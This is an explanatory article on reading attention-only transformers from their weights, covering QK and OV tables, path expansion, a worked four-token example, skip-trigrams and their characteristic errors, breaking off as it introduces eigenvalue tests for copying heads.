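# Reading attention-only transformers from their weights: QK and OV circuits, skip-trigrams and induction heads

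## What a small transformer computes and what it means to read its weights

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A small model has tens of millions of them, and a large one has many billions. Anyone with a copy of the model can print out its weights, but working out what they compute is much harder. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover the procedure a trained network carries out, much as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program.

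In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied transformers with at most two layers. They multiplied the models' weight matrices to get tables that relate words to words. These tables showed much of what the models had learned. This is weight-only analysis, which means drawing conclusions about a network from its trained weights, without running it on any text.

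### From a text to a prediction

Before a transformer with a single attention layer can process the text "the cat saw the", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, and rarer ones are split into pieces. In this example, we assume each word is one token, so there are four positions, and the first and last hold the same token.

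The embedding matrix, W_E, has one column for every item in the vocabulary, and the model looks up each token's column. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a column typically holds 768 numbers. If "the" appears twice, both copies start with the same numbers. Each position then has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. A layer never overwrites the stream, so it can cancel something there only by adding its negative.

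An attention layer moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the residual stream at the fourth position by its query matrix, W_Q, to get a query, which is a vector of 64 numbers. It also multiplies the residual stream at each of the four positions by its key matrix, W_K, to get a key of the same length. The score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by 8 (the square root of the vectors' length). The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If the scores for the four positions are 0, 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.08, 0.61, 0.22 and 0.08. These weights are the head's attention pattern at the fourth position. Any later positions would get no weight, because a position can attend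 only to itself and earlier positions.

The attention pattern determines which positions the head reads from, and two more matrices determine what it adds to the stream. The value matrix, W_V, turns the stream at each position into a value, also 64 numbers long, and the head averages the four values, weighted by the attention pattern. In the example, the value from "cat" has by far the largest weight. The usual shorthand is that the head "attends" from "the", the destination token, to "cat", the source token. The output matrix, W_O, expands the average back to 768 numbers, and the head adds the result to the stream at the fourth position.

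Elhage and colleagues emphasize the separation between these two jobs. Queries and keys determine how much each source token counts, while values and outputs determine what effect an attended token has. The original description of the transformer concatenates the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix, which obscures the fact that each head has its own block of that matrix and adds its own contribution. Written head by head, the stream after the layer is the embedding plus twelve terms, one for each head. Later introductions such as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) present the whole architecture in this additive way.

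To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the fourth position by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row per vocabulary item. This gives one number per item, called its logit, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit by 1 multiplies its probability relative to every other token's by *e*, or about 2.7. So if the vector the head added at the fourth position points in a similar direction to the row for "cat", the continuation "the cat saw the cat" becomes more likely. "Cat" is then both the source token and the output token, which means the head has copied it.

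A model with no layers applies the unembedding directly to the token embedding, so its prediction after "the" depends only on "the". In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads operate on a residual stream that already contains what the first layer added.

### What an ordinary transformer has besides attention

In an ordinary transformer, every attention layer is paired with an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector, typically to four times its length, and the entries of this longer vector are the layer's neurons. Each neuron's value then goes through a nonlinear activation function. The simplest common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values alone. A second matrix shrinks the result to the original length, and the layer adds it to the residual stream. Because of the activation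 function, no single matrix can represent the whole layer, so we can't multiply weights through it.

MLPs hold about two thirds of the weights in a transformer layer. With a residual stream of width *d*, the two MLP matrices hold 8*d*² weights and the four attention matrices hold about 4*d*². One present-day model, examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, each with attention and an MLP, and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions.

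The other standard part is layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers from becoming too large or too small during training. Each time a layer takes its input from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Every step is a fixed operation except the division, because the spread differs between inputs.

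### Why a single weight means nothing on its own

Before the work on transformers, some of the same researchers had tried to read the weights of image-recognition networks. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to the assembly instructions of a compiled program. Every instruction is visible, but a reader learns little from a line that adds one register to another until they know what the registers hold. The researchers called this the problem of contextualising a weight. In image networks they could often solve it one neuron at a time, by generating a picture that strongly excites the neuron and using that picture as its label.

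The coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary. In a stream with only two dimensions, the embedding of "cat" might be (1, 0) and the unembedding row for "sat" might be (2, 0). Their dot product, 2, is what "cat" contributes directly to the logit of "sat". Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees changes every weight, giving (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 1.41), but the dot product is still 2, so the model behaves the same.

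The same holds for the full network. Let R be any rotation of the stream. Multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and every matrix that takes input from it by the inverse, Rᵀ. Wherever a writing matrix meets a reading one, the two cancel:

(W_read Rᵀ)(R W_write) = W_read W_write

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to all the matrices of a model with 200 million parameters. Its prediction error changed by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random starts. For this test they had replaced layer normalisation with a variant that doesn't subtract the average, because the subtraction singles out one direction (the one in which all entries are equal). This is a small obstacle, since the subtraction can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *Output-aware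 Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Engineers now routinely rotate the residual stream when compressing full-sized models. *QuaRot* (2024) and *ConQuR* (2026) both do this so that rounding its values to a few bits causes less error, and before the rounding the rotated model is equivalent to the original.

This freedom also seems to show up in trained models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine separately trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small public language model. McCann had to apply a large rotation to line up the internal vectors of two copies, and statistically these rotations looked like random draws. Coordinate 300 in one copy therefore has no particular relation to coordinate 300 in another, even though the two models do much the same thing.

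Trained models do have a few coordinates with unusually large values, which the rotation argument gives no reason to expect. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah counted 20 to 60 of them, out of 1,280, in a typical layer. They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, whose steps do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The outliers appeared only with Adam. So the architecture has no preferred axes, but training can produce unusually large values along some axes. These outliers are little help in reading the weights, because their size does not indicate what they represent.

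The vocabulary does have a fixed meaning. Column 1,000 of the embedding matrix belongs to a known token, and so does row 1,000 of the unembedding matrix. If we multiply weight matrices together until the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens, the arbitrary axes in the middle cancel, as they did for "cat" and "sat", and each entry of the product relates a pair of known tokens.

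### The claim, and the alternatives to it

An attention-only transformer has layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues wrote that a one-layer model of this kind is an ensemble of bigram and skip-trigram models, and that the tables "can be accessed directly from the weights, without running the model". A bigram table scores each possible next token given the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A skip-trigram has the form "A ... B C", where an earlier token A changes the score of C as the next token when the current token is B. In "keep ... in mind", the source token is "keep", the destination token is "in" and the output token is "mind".

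An alternative to reading the weights is to test the model's outputs. For example, a researcher can check whether a model tends to repeat an earlier noun after "the" by running it on a few thousand sentences and recording the probability it assigns to that noun. This measures the behaviour of the whole network, but it doesn't reveal the mechanism and covers only the sentences tested.

A researcher can also study activations, the vectors and attention patterns the network produces while processing a given text. Most interpretability work does this. It might find a head that attends from "the" to "cat" in the example sentence, which is much more informative than the output alone. But the finding depends on the inputs. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) argued for interpreting parameters directly, partly because conclusions from activations may not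 carry over to other inputs.

Reading a model's weights is attractive because they are the same for every input. This offers almost no advantage in a zero-layer model, whose prediction depends on one token. Running the model once for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would produce the same table as multiplying its two matrices. With attention, the prediction can depend on many tokens. The models of Elhage and colleagues accept up to 2,048 tokens, and the number of possible texts of that length has more than 9,600 digits. A test set can cover only a tiny fraction of these texts, so a table that correctly described the model on all of them would be a real gain.

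The weights determine what the network would do with any text, including text that never occurs, but they don't show which entries matter in practice. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 note, gives an example from a one-layer model (one that does include an MLP). The largest direct weight from the token "IN" is to the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The entry correctly describes the network, but it isn't something useful that the network learned.

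### The models and what the analysis leaves out

Elhage and colleagues trained models with zero, one and two layers, while GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96. Most of their models have 12 heads per layer with 64 dimensions each, which gives a 768-dimensional residual stream, and one example has 32 heads with 128 dimensions each. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the embedding and unembedding matrices of a typical model have about 38 million weights each. A layer of attention heads adds only about 2.4 million.

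The biggest simplification by far is that these models have no MLP layers. The researchers called this a dramatic change to the architecture and said they made it because attention heads raised new problems worth isolating and because they had made much less progress with MLPs. They considered the other simplifications superficial.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" leaves biases, the constants that many layers add to their results, out of its equations. The equations still cover models with biases, because one can add to the residual stream a dimension that always equals one and store the constants as ordinary weights on it.

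Layer normalisation takes more care, because the trained models do use it. Its fixed parts can be folded into the adjacent matrices, but the division by the spread remains as a scaling factor that varies from input to input. At the first attention layer, the stream contains only token embeddings, so one can normalise every column of the embedding matrix once and then ignore the step, as the group did for its one-layer tables. This shortcut does not work for deeper layers.

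Without position information, a head could not distinguish the first "the" from the last. Many transformers add a position vector to the token embedding, which puts information about word order in the residual stream. The models described here instead add position vectors only in the attention heads, immediately before multiplying by W_Q and W_K. The vectors can therefore influence where a head attends, but they are never part of the information it moves, and the residual stream initially contains only the token embedding. Rotary position encoding, a popular later method, also keeps position out of the residual stream.

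## Multiplying the weights together: QK matrices, OV matrices and path expansion

### A model with no layers

Write *t* for the current token's one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. A zero-layer transformer applies only the embedding and the unembedding, so its logits are

W_U W_E *t*

The product W_U W_E has one row and one column for each of the roughly 50,000 vocabulary items. Multiplying it by *t* picks out a single column. The column for "the" holds the logits of every possible next token after "the".

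Training changes the weights so that the tokens that really came next get more probability. How this acts on one entry of the table, the logit of token *b* after token *a*, follows from a formula in Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*. The loss, which training tries to reduce, changes with this logit at the rate

(frequency of *a*) × (model's probability of *b* after *a* − observed frequency of *b* after *a*)

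If the model gives "cat" a 10% chance after "the" but "cat" follows "the" only 2% of the time, raising the logit for "cat" would increase the loss, so training lowers it. This stops when the two percentages match, so the model's probabilities move towards the bigram frequencies of the training text. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves that the logits producing a given set of probabilities are the logarithms of those probabilities, with the same constant added to each. This is why Elhage and colleagues describe the optimal W_U W_E as an approximation to the bigram log-likelihood. If "cat" follows "the" twice as often as "dog" does, its entry should be higher by log 2, or about 0.69. Because the constant can take any value, only differences between entries in the same column matter.

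Before training, a model with a vocabulary of V tokens gives each a probability of about 1/V. By the formula above, the first training step therefore adds to each table entry an amount proportional to the frequency of *a* times (observed frequency of *b* after *a* − 1/V), rather than a logarithm. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the output matrix of an attention-only transformer stays close to this expression early in training. The theoretical model has one residual dimension per vocabulary item, so it needs no separate embedding. The researchers also trained a three-layer version on simple stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At a low learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and learned output matrices stayed above 0.998 for 100 passes through the data. At a rate ten times higher, it was still above 0.7 at the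 end of training, when the loss had fallen from 8.00, the value for uniform guessing, to 5.35.

Older word embeddings have a similar optimum. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) recounts a 2014 result by Levy and Goldberg about word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from how often words occur near each other. With enough dimensions, each entry in the optimal table of dot products is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance.

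A real zero-layer model doesn't have enough dimensions to reproduce the true table of log-probabilities exactly. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, W_U W_E has rank at most 768, whereas the true table could have a rank in the tens of thousands. Yang and colleagues show that if the true rank exceeds the width by more than one, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. The error need not be severe, since Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability in every context.

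Learning such a table is harder than expressing it. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer of width 576 on an invented language in which every text is one token repeated, so the bigram table has each token followed by itself. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, training failed to converge properly at any learning rate they tried, although the training data contained each token about 300 times on average.

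In models with at least one layer, other components predict some of the bigram statistics, so Elhage and colleagues expect W_U W_E to represent only the rest.

### Rewriting a head as two matrices

An attention head has four weight matrices, but they act only in pairs. Take a destination position *i* with stream vector x_i and a source position *j* with stream vector x_j. The query is W_Q x_i and the key is W_K x_j, so their dot product is

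(W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j

The product in brackets is the QK matrix, W_QK. Dividing the result by 8 gives the attention score, and the softmax over all the scores at position *i* gives the weights A_ij.

On the output side, the head averages the values W_V x_j with these weights and multiplies the average by W_O. Since multiplying by a matrix and taking a weighted sum can happen in either order, the output at position *i* is

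Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V) x_j

Here the product in brackets is the OV matrix, W_OV. Each product is a 768 by 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, six times as many as its two factors combined. The outputs are identical, but no one would run a model this way, which Elhage and colleagues call "horribly inefficient".

Both products have rank at most 64, because everything passes through a vector of 64 numbers. A head can therefore read from only a small part of the stream and write to a similarly small part. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compared heads within one layer of a trained language model and found that the parts the heads read from overlapped about as much as random ones would, or slightly less.

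### Why the products are the right things to read

The separate factors can change without any change in what the head does. Let M be any invertible 64-by-64 matrix. Replace W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K. Then

(M W_Q)ᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (Mᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

and every attention score stays the same. The values and outputs have the same freedom: replacing W_V with N W_V and W_O with W_O N⁻¹ leaves W_O W_V alone. A researcher who interpreted the seventeenth entry of a key vector would be interpreting something that M can alter at will.

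In *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) show that, for a single attention layer, the invertible changes above are the only small changes to the weights that preserve the layer's output on every input, provided all the factors have full rank and no two heads share the same QK matrix. Under those conditions, the layer's behaviour determines the products, at least locally. It doesn't determine the numbering of the heads because, as *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) notes, reordering them only reorders a sum.

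Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, exploited the redundancy further by training models with the query matrix fixed to the identity. After they adjusted the learning rate and the scaling of the scores, a model with 117 million parameters reached the same validation loss as a standard one with 124 million. Fixing the query matrix this way uses both the freedom within each head and the freedom to change the coordinates of the residual stream.

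That second freedom still affects the entries of W_QK and W_OV, so these matrices become readable only when the embedding and unembedding connect them to tokens.

### Expanding the model into paths

In a one-layer model, the unembedding acts on the sum of the token's embedding and the output of each head. Since the stream vector at position *j* was just W_E t_j when the heads acted on it, the logits at position *i* are

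W_U (W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij W_OV^h W_E t_j)

where *h* runs over the heads. Multiplying out the bracket gives

W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. The first term is the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding, the same product as in the zero-layer model. Each remaining term follows a route through one head. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms, which sum exactly to the model's output if we ignore layer normalisation. The group credits Dong and colleagues with deriving the same structure earlier, while studying what attention networks can express.

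Layer normalisation before the unembedding divides the final vector at a position by one number. This scales all 13 terms by the same factor, so their relative sizes do not change.

### What the two tables mean

For each head, the path expansion contains a token-by-token table, W_U W_OV W_E, called the OV table. Each column corresponds to a source token and each row to an output token. An entry is the amount the head would add to the output token's logit if it gave all its attention to the source token. With an attention weight of 0.3, the head adds 0.3 times the entry. The destination token affects this contribution only through the attention weight, so two destinations that attend equally to "cat" receive the same contribution from it.

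The attention weights come from a second table. Substituting the embeddings into the score gives

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j

and the matrix in brackets is the QK table. Its rows are destination tokens and its columns are source tokens. An entry, divided by 8, is the score that the pair gets before the softmax. Adding the same number to every entry of a row makes no difference, because the softmax compares sources for one destination. A score of 5 in the row for "the" therefore can't be compared directly with a score of 5 in the row for "saw".

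The QK and OV tables both include the source token, so they can be combined into skip-trigrams. For the source token "keep", the QK table shows which destination tokens attend to it, and the OV table shows which output tokens it makes more likely.

Some papers use other names. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* calls the OV table the "full OV circuit". It writes token vectors as rows, so it reverses the order of multiplication. Its tables have sources as rows and outputs as columns.

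The QK table leaves out position. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, the vectors that meet in the score are x_i + p_i and x_j + p_j, where p stands for the position vectors. Multiplying out gives four terms:

x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_QK p_j + p_iᵀ W_QK x_j + p_iᵀ W_QK p_j

Only the first term is in the QK table. The others also come from the weights, but if a head's last term is large, the head will attend mostly by position, whatever its QK table contains.

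With rotary position encoding, the model rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions. The score then depends on the two tokens and the distance between them, while the OV matrix stays fixed, as *RoVE* (2026) sets out. Because the rotation comes between W_Q and W_K, it restricts which matrices M can cancel there. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that values and outputs act after the model has computed the attention weights, so the rotation does not restrict which matrices can cancel between them.

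### A complete example with four tokens

A model small enough to work by hand has four tokens, a residual stream of three dimensions and one head of width 1. It has no position vectors, biases or layer normalisation. Its embeddings and unembeddings are:

| Token | Embedding (column of W_E) | Unembedding (row of W_U) |
|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
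| dog | (0, 1, −1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| saw | (−1, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The head has W_Q = (2, 0, 0), W_K = (0, 1, 0) and W_V = (0, 0, 1). Its output matrix W_O is the column (0, 0, −2). The head has width 1, so dividing the scores by √1 leaves them unchanged.

The direct-path table comes from multiplying each unembedding row by each embedding column:

| Output ↓ / current → | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
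| the | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| saw | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

After "the", this table favours "cat" and "dog" equally. After either animal it favours "saw".

For the QK table, the queries of the four tokens are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and their keys are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Each entry is a query times a key:

| Destination ↓ / source → | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
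| the | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

So "the" attends to animals. For the OV table, the values of the tokens are 0, 1, −1 and 0, and W_U W_O is the column (0, 2, −2, 0):

| Output ↓ / source → | the | cat | dog | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

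Attending to "cat" raises the logit for "cat" and lowers the logit for "dog", and attending to "dog" does the reverse. Together, the tables describe a head that copies an earlier animal word after "the".

Now take the text "the cat saw the" and predict the next token. The row for "the" in the QK table gives the four positions scores of 0, 2, 0 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives 1, 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 10.39, so the attention weights are about 0.10, 0.71, 0.10 and 0.10. The columns of the OV table for "the" and "saw" are zero, so only "cat" contributes:

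| Output | Direct path | Head: 0.71 × column for "cat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| cat | 1 | 1.42 | 2.42 |
| dog | 1 | −1.42 | −0.42 |
| saw | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary forward pass gives the same result. The four values are 0, 1, 0 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.71. Multiplying by W_O gives (0, 0, −1.42), and adding this to the embedding of "the" gives a final stream vector of (1, 0, −1.42). Its dot products with the four unembedding rows are −1, 2.42, −0.42 and 0. The softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 85%, compared with 40% from the direct path alone.

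The example also shows why it is worth multiplying the matrices all the way out to tokens. The OV table shows copying, because the unembedding uses the third coordinate with the opposite sign from the embedding. W_OV alone looks like it removes information, since it reads that coordinate from the residual stream and writes it back multiplied by −2. Elhage and colleagues warn that W_U need not be the inverse of W_E, despite being called the unembedding.

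### Frozen attention patterns

Elhage and colleagues justify treating the two tables separately with a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every attention pattern. Then run it again with those patterns held fixed, whatever the tokens are. In the second run the A_ij in the path expansion are constants, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens' one-hot vectors. Each token makes its own contribution and the contributions add up. (With layer normalisation, one has to fix its divisor as well.)

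The attention pattern is nonlinear because it is a softmax over the scores of all tokens in the context so far. Changing one token can change the weight on every other token.

If "dog" replaces "saw" in the example, the text becomes "the cat dog the". With the old attention pattern frozen, "cat" keeps its weight of 0.71 and "dog" gets the 0.10 that "saw" had, so the logit of "cat" is 1 + 1.42 − 0.19, or about 2.23. When the model recomputes the pattern, both words score 2 and get weights of 0.44. Their contributions cancel, and the logit of "cat" is 1. The QK entry for "the" and "cat" is 2 in both cases. A one-layer model is therefore linear given its attention patterns, and the tables give the exact scores used to compute those patterns, but no single QK entry determines an attention weight.

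### Working with tables of 2.5 billion entries

With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Stored at four bytes per entry, one table takes 10 gigabytes, and a layer of 12 heads has 24 of them. Fortunately they are all products of much smaller matrices. The OV table is

(W_U W_O)(W_V W_E)

where the first bracket is 50,000 by 64 and the second is 64 by 50,000. Together they hold 6.4 million numbers, about 26 megabytes. Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the tables in this form, split at the narrowest point, and computing individual rows or columns when needed.

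The rank of each table is therefore at most 64. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) gives the rank limit for each part of a one-layer model: the width of the stream for the direct path, the width of the queries and keys for the QK table, and the width of the values for the OV table. In that paper's toy models, the number of facts an attention layer can store depends more on the value width than on the query-key width.

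Low rank also means that a head can't set the entries of its table independently. A table that raised each token's own logit and changed nothing else would be a multiple of the identity matrix, which has rank 50,000. In the four-token example, the rank is 1, so the head can't raise "cat" after seeing "cat" without also lowering "dog".

Elhage and colleagues summarize an OV table by its eigenvalues to look for heads that copy. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of source tokens raises the logits of that same combination.

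Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000-by-50,000 matrix directly would be very expensive, but the factors offer a shortcut. Call them A and B, so that the table is AB, and suppose that ABv = λv for some λ other than zero. Multiplying both sides by B gives

BA(Bv) = λ(Bv)

so λ is also an eigenvalue of BA, and the same argument works in reverse. BA is only 64 by 64. The usual algorithms take time proportional to the cube of a matrix's size, which makes this step nearly 500 million times cheaper. The table's remaining eigenvalues are all zero.

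In the example, BA is a single number, the sum of each token's value times its entry in W_U W_O, which is 1 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 4. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 4 is "cat" minus "dog", since applying the OV table to (0, 1, −1, 0) gives (0, 4, −4, 0). The table's diagonal also adds up to 4, because the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues equals the sum of its diagonal.

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses the same QK and OV tables for a similar analysis of small models trained to work out which of two named people a sentence should mention next. The shortcut of swapping the factors preserves the non-zero eigenvalues, but it generally changes the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors. Singular values therefore need a different method.

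## What the tables of one-layer models show

### Skip-trigrams

A skip-trigram is a pair of entries, one from a head's QK table and one from its OV table, that share a source token. For source token A, destination token B and output token C, the QK entry determines how strongly B attends to A, and the OV entry gives the effect of A on the logit of C. The gap between A and B can be any length, including zero. Elhage and colleagues took the name from "skip-gram", a term from earlier work on word embeddings.

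With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one head has 125 trillion possible skip-trigrams, too many to read through, so Elhage and colleagues searched for large entries. They picked a source token and sorted its column in the QK table to find the destination tokens with the highest scores for it. Then they sorted its column in the OV table to find the output tokens whose logits it raises most. For the examples in their paper, they chose source tokens that showed something interesting, but the destinations and outputs are the top entries unless an ellipsis marks a gap. They also published long listings that they had not selected by hand.

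These listings need some rule for deciding which source tokens come first. According to Schoeninger (2023), who wrote notes on the paper for a reading group, the rule is to rank them by

(largest QK entry) × (largest OV entry) × (frequency of the token)^0.1

The exponent is so small that a token a thousand times rarer than another is down-weighted by only a factor of two. The listings therefore favour strong effects over common ones, and a skip-trigram near the top may hardly affect the model's average loss.

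### What the large entries contain

Most of the heads in these models devote much of their capacity to copying. In the OV table, a source token raises its own logit and, to a lesser extent, the logits of similar tokens. In the QK table, destination tokens attend only to source tokens that could plausibly come next, which restricts where the copying happens. The four-token model above works the same way. Elhage and colleagues call this copying a primitive form of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions.

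Some of the copying exists because of how the tokenizer treats spaces. It usually attaches a space to the word after it, so " Ralph" is one token. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark there is no space, and the tokenizer splits the rarer form "Ralph" into "R" and "alph". Some heads partly specialize in this case. At "R", such a head attends back to " Ralph" and raises the logit of "alph". This copies the name even if the token "alph" has not appeared earlier in the text.

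The table below gives some of the skip-trigrams that Elhage and colleagues found, including several that Schoeninger lists.

| Source | Destination | Output | Where the pattern comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| `lambda` | `$\` | `lambda` | Greek letters in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| `nbsp` | `>&` | `nbsp` | the code for a fixed space in HTML |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | a name without its leading space |
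| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | the Knesset, Israel's parliament |
| `open` | `,` | `rb`, `wb`, `r`, `w` | the mode for opening a file in Python |
| `<tbody>` | `<` | `td` | cells in an HTML table |
| new line, two tabs | new line, one tab | `else`, `elif`, `except` | the end of an indented block in Python |
| "back" | "and" | "forth" | a set phrase |

The Python example in the second-to-last row depends on the tokenizer merging a line break and the tabs after it into one token, so that a single token encodes how deeply a line is indented. A drop from two tabs to one makes `else` a likely continuation. The LaTeX example also reflects the tokenizer, which keeps the backslash separate from the command that follows it.

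"Israel ... K nes" makes little sense to a reader who has never heard of the Knesset. The researchers suggest typing a puzzling skip-trigram into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. The tables come entirely from the weights, but interpreting an entry can require knowledge of the world that the model was trained to predict.

A few heads attend mainly by position. One head that Elhage and colleagues show attends to either the current token or the one before it. Their explanation of how a single layer can do this relies on the position vectors, which consist of sines and cosines. For one frequency ω, position *i* has the pair (cos ω*i*, sin ω*i*), and moving one position along the text turns the pair by the angle ω. W_QK can include a rotation by this same angle, which turns the pair for position *j* into the pair for *j* + 1. The position part of the score is then

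cos(ω(*i* − *j* − 1))

which is largest when *j* = *i* − 1, the previous position. A rotation by twice the angle would select the position two back. With only one frequency the peak would repeat at regular intervals, but adding several frequencies leaves one clear maximum.

### Errors that follow from the factored form

A head doesn't store a separate number for each skip-trigram. Its effect on output *c*, given source *a* and destination *b*, has the form

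f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

where f₁ is the attention weight and f₂ is the OV entry. No factor contains both *b* and *c*. Once the head has attended to *a*, what it writes no longer depends on where it attended from.

This causes trouble when one source takes part in two phrases. Suppose a head has learned both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Let "in" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5 and let "at" give it 0.4. Let the OV entries from "keep" be 3 for "mind" and 2.5 for "bay". Multiplying gives all four combinations:

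| Destination | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| at | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The head therefore also supports "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". With these numbers, it adds more to "bay" after "in" than after "at", even though the correct phrase is "keep ... at bay".

The problem would remain with other numbers. Softmax makes attention weights positive, so the head can raise "mind" after "in" only if f₂(keep, mind) is positive, and "bay" after "at" only if f₂(keep, bay) is positive. All four products are then positive. The rest of the text can change the size of the effects by changing the attention weights, but it can't change their sign.

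The direct path could offset the error by lowering the logit of "bay" after "in". But it depends only on the current token, so it would lower that logit just as much in texts that don't contain "keep".

Elhage and colleagues call these errors skip-trigram "bugs" and report seeing them often. Their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but similar ones are very common in the full listings. The bugs matter for the method because a researcher can predict them from the two tables before running the model on any text. Testing would probably miss the "keep ... in bay" bug, since ordinary text almost never contains that phrase.

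The prediction covers only the head's contribution, and other heads and the direct path may outweigh the error in the model's final answer. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the bugs reduce the model's prediction accuracy. Calling the entry a bug takes some knowledge of English, because in the tables "keep ... in bay" is as valid a skip-trigram as "keep ... in mind".

A model with enough heads can avoid the problem by giving each phrase to a different head. Researchers at Anthropic later tested what happens when a model has too few (*Circuits Updates — May 2023*). They trained small one-layer models on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They chose skip-trigrams like the two "keep" phrases, where several destinations attend to the same source but need different outputs. When the data contained more of these than the model had heads, the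 model spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explains that two heads are enough to represent many such skip-trigrams without error. For the "keep" phrases, one head always attends from the current token to itself and adds, say, 3 to "mind" after "in" and 3 to "bay" after "at". The other head attends to "keep" if the text contains it and then adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the current token and subtracts the same 3. The two contributions cancel unless "keep" has occurred, so the model gets both phrases right and never raises "bay" after "in".

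In this solution, the column for "keep" is zero in both OV tables. A search for large entries under "keep" would find nothing, although the model has learned both phrases perfectly. The heads in the models that Anthropic trained did not have such distinct roles, since each head implemented some of the skip-trigrams. Still, the example shows that searching one head at a time can miss a pattern that depends on two heads.

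### Testing a head for copying

Searching for large entries finds individual patterns but doesn't show what a head mostly does. Elhage and colleagues wanted a test for copying that they could run automatically on every OV table, so they used the table's eigenvalues.

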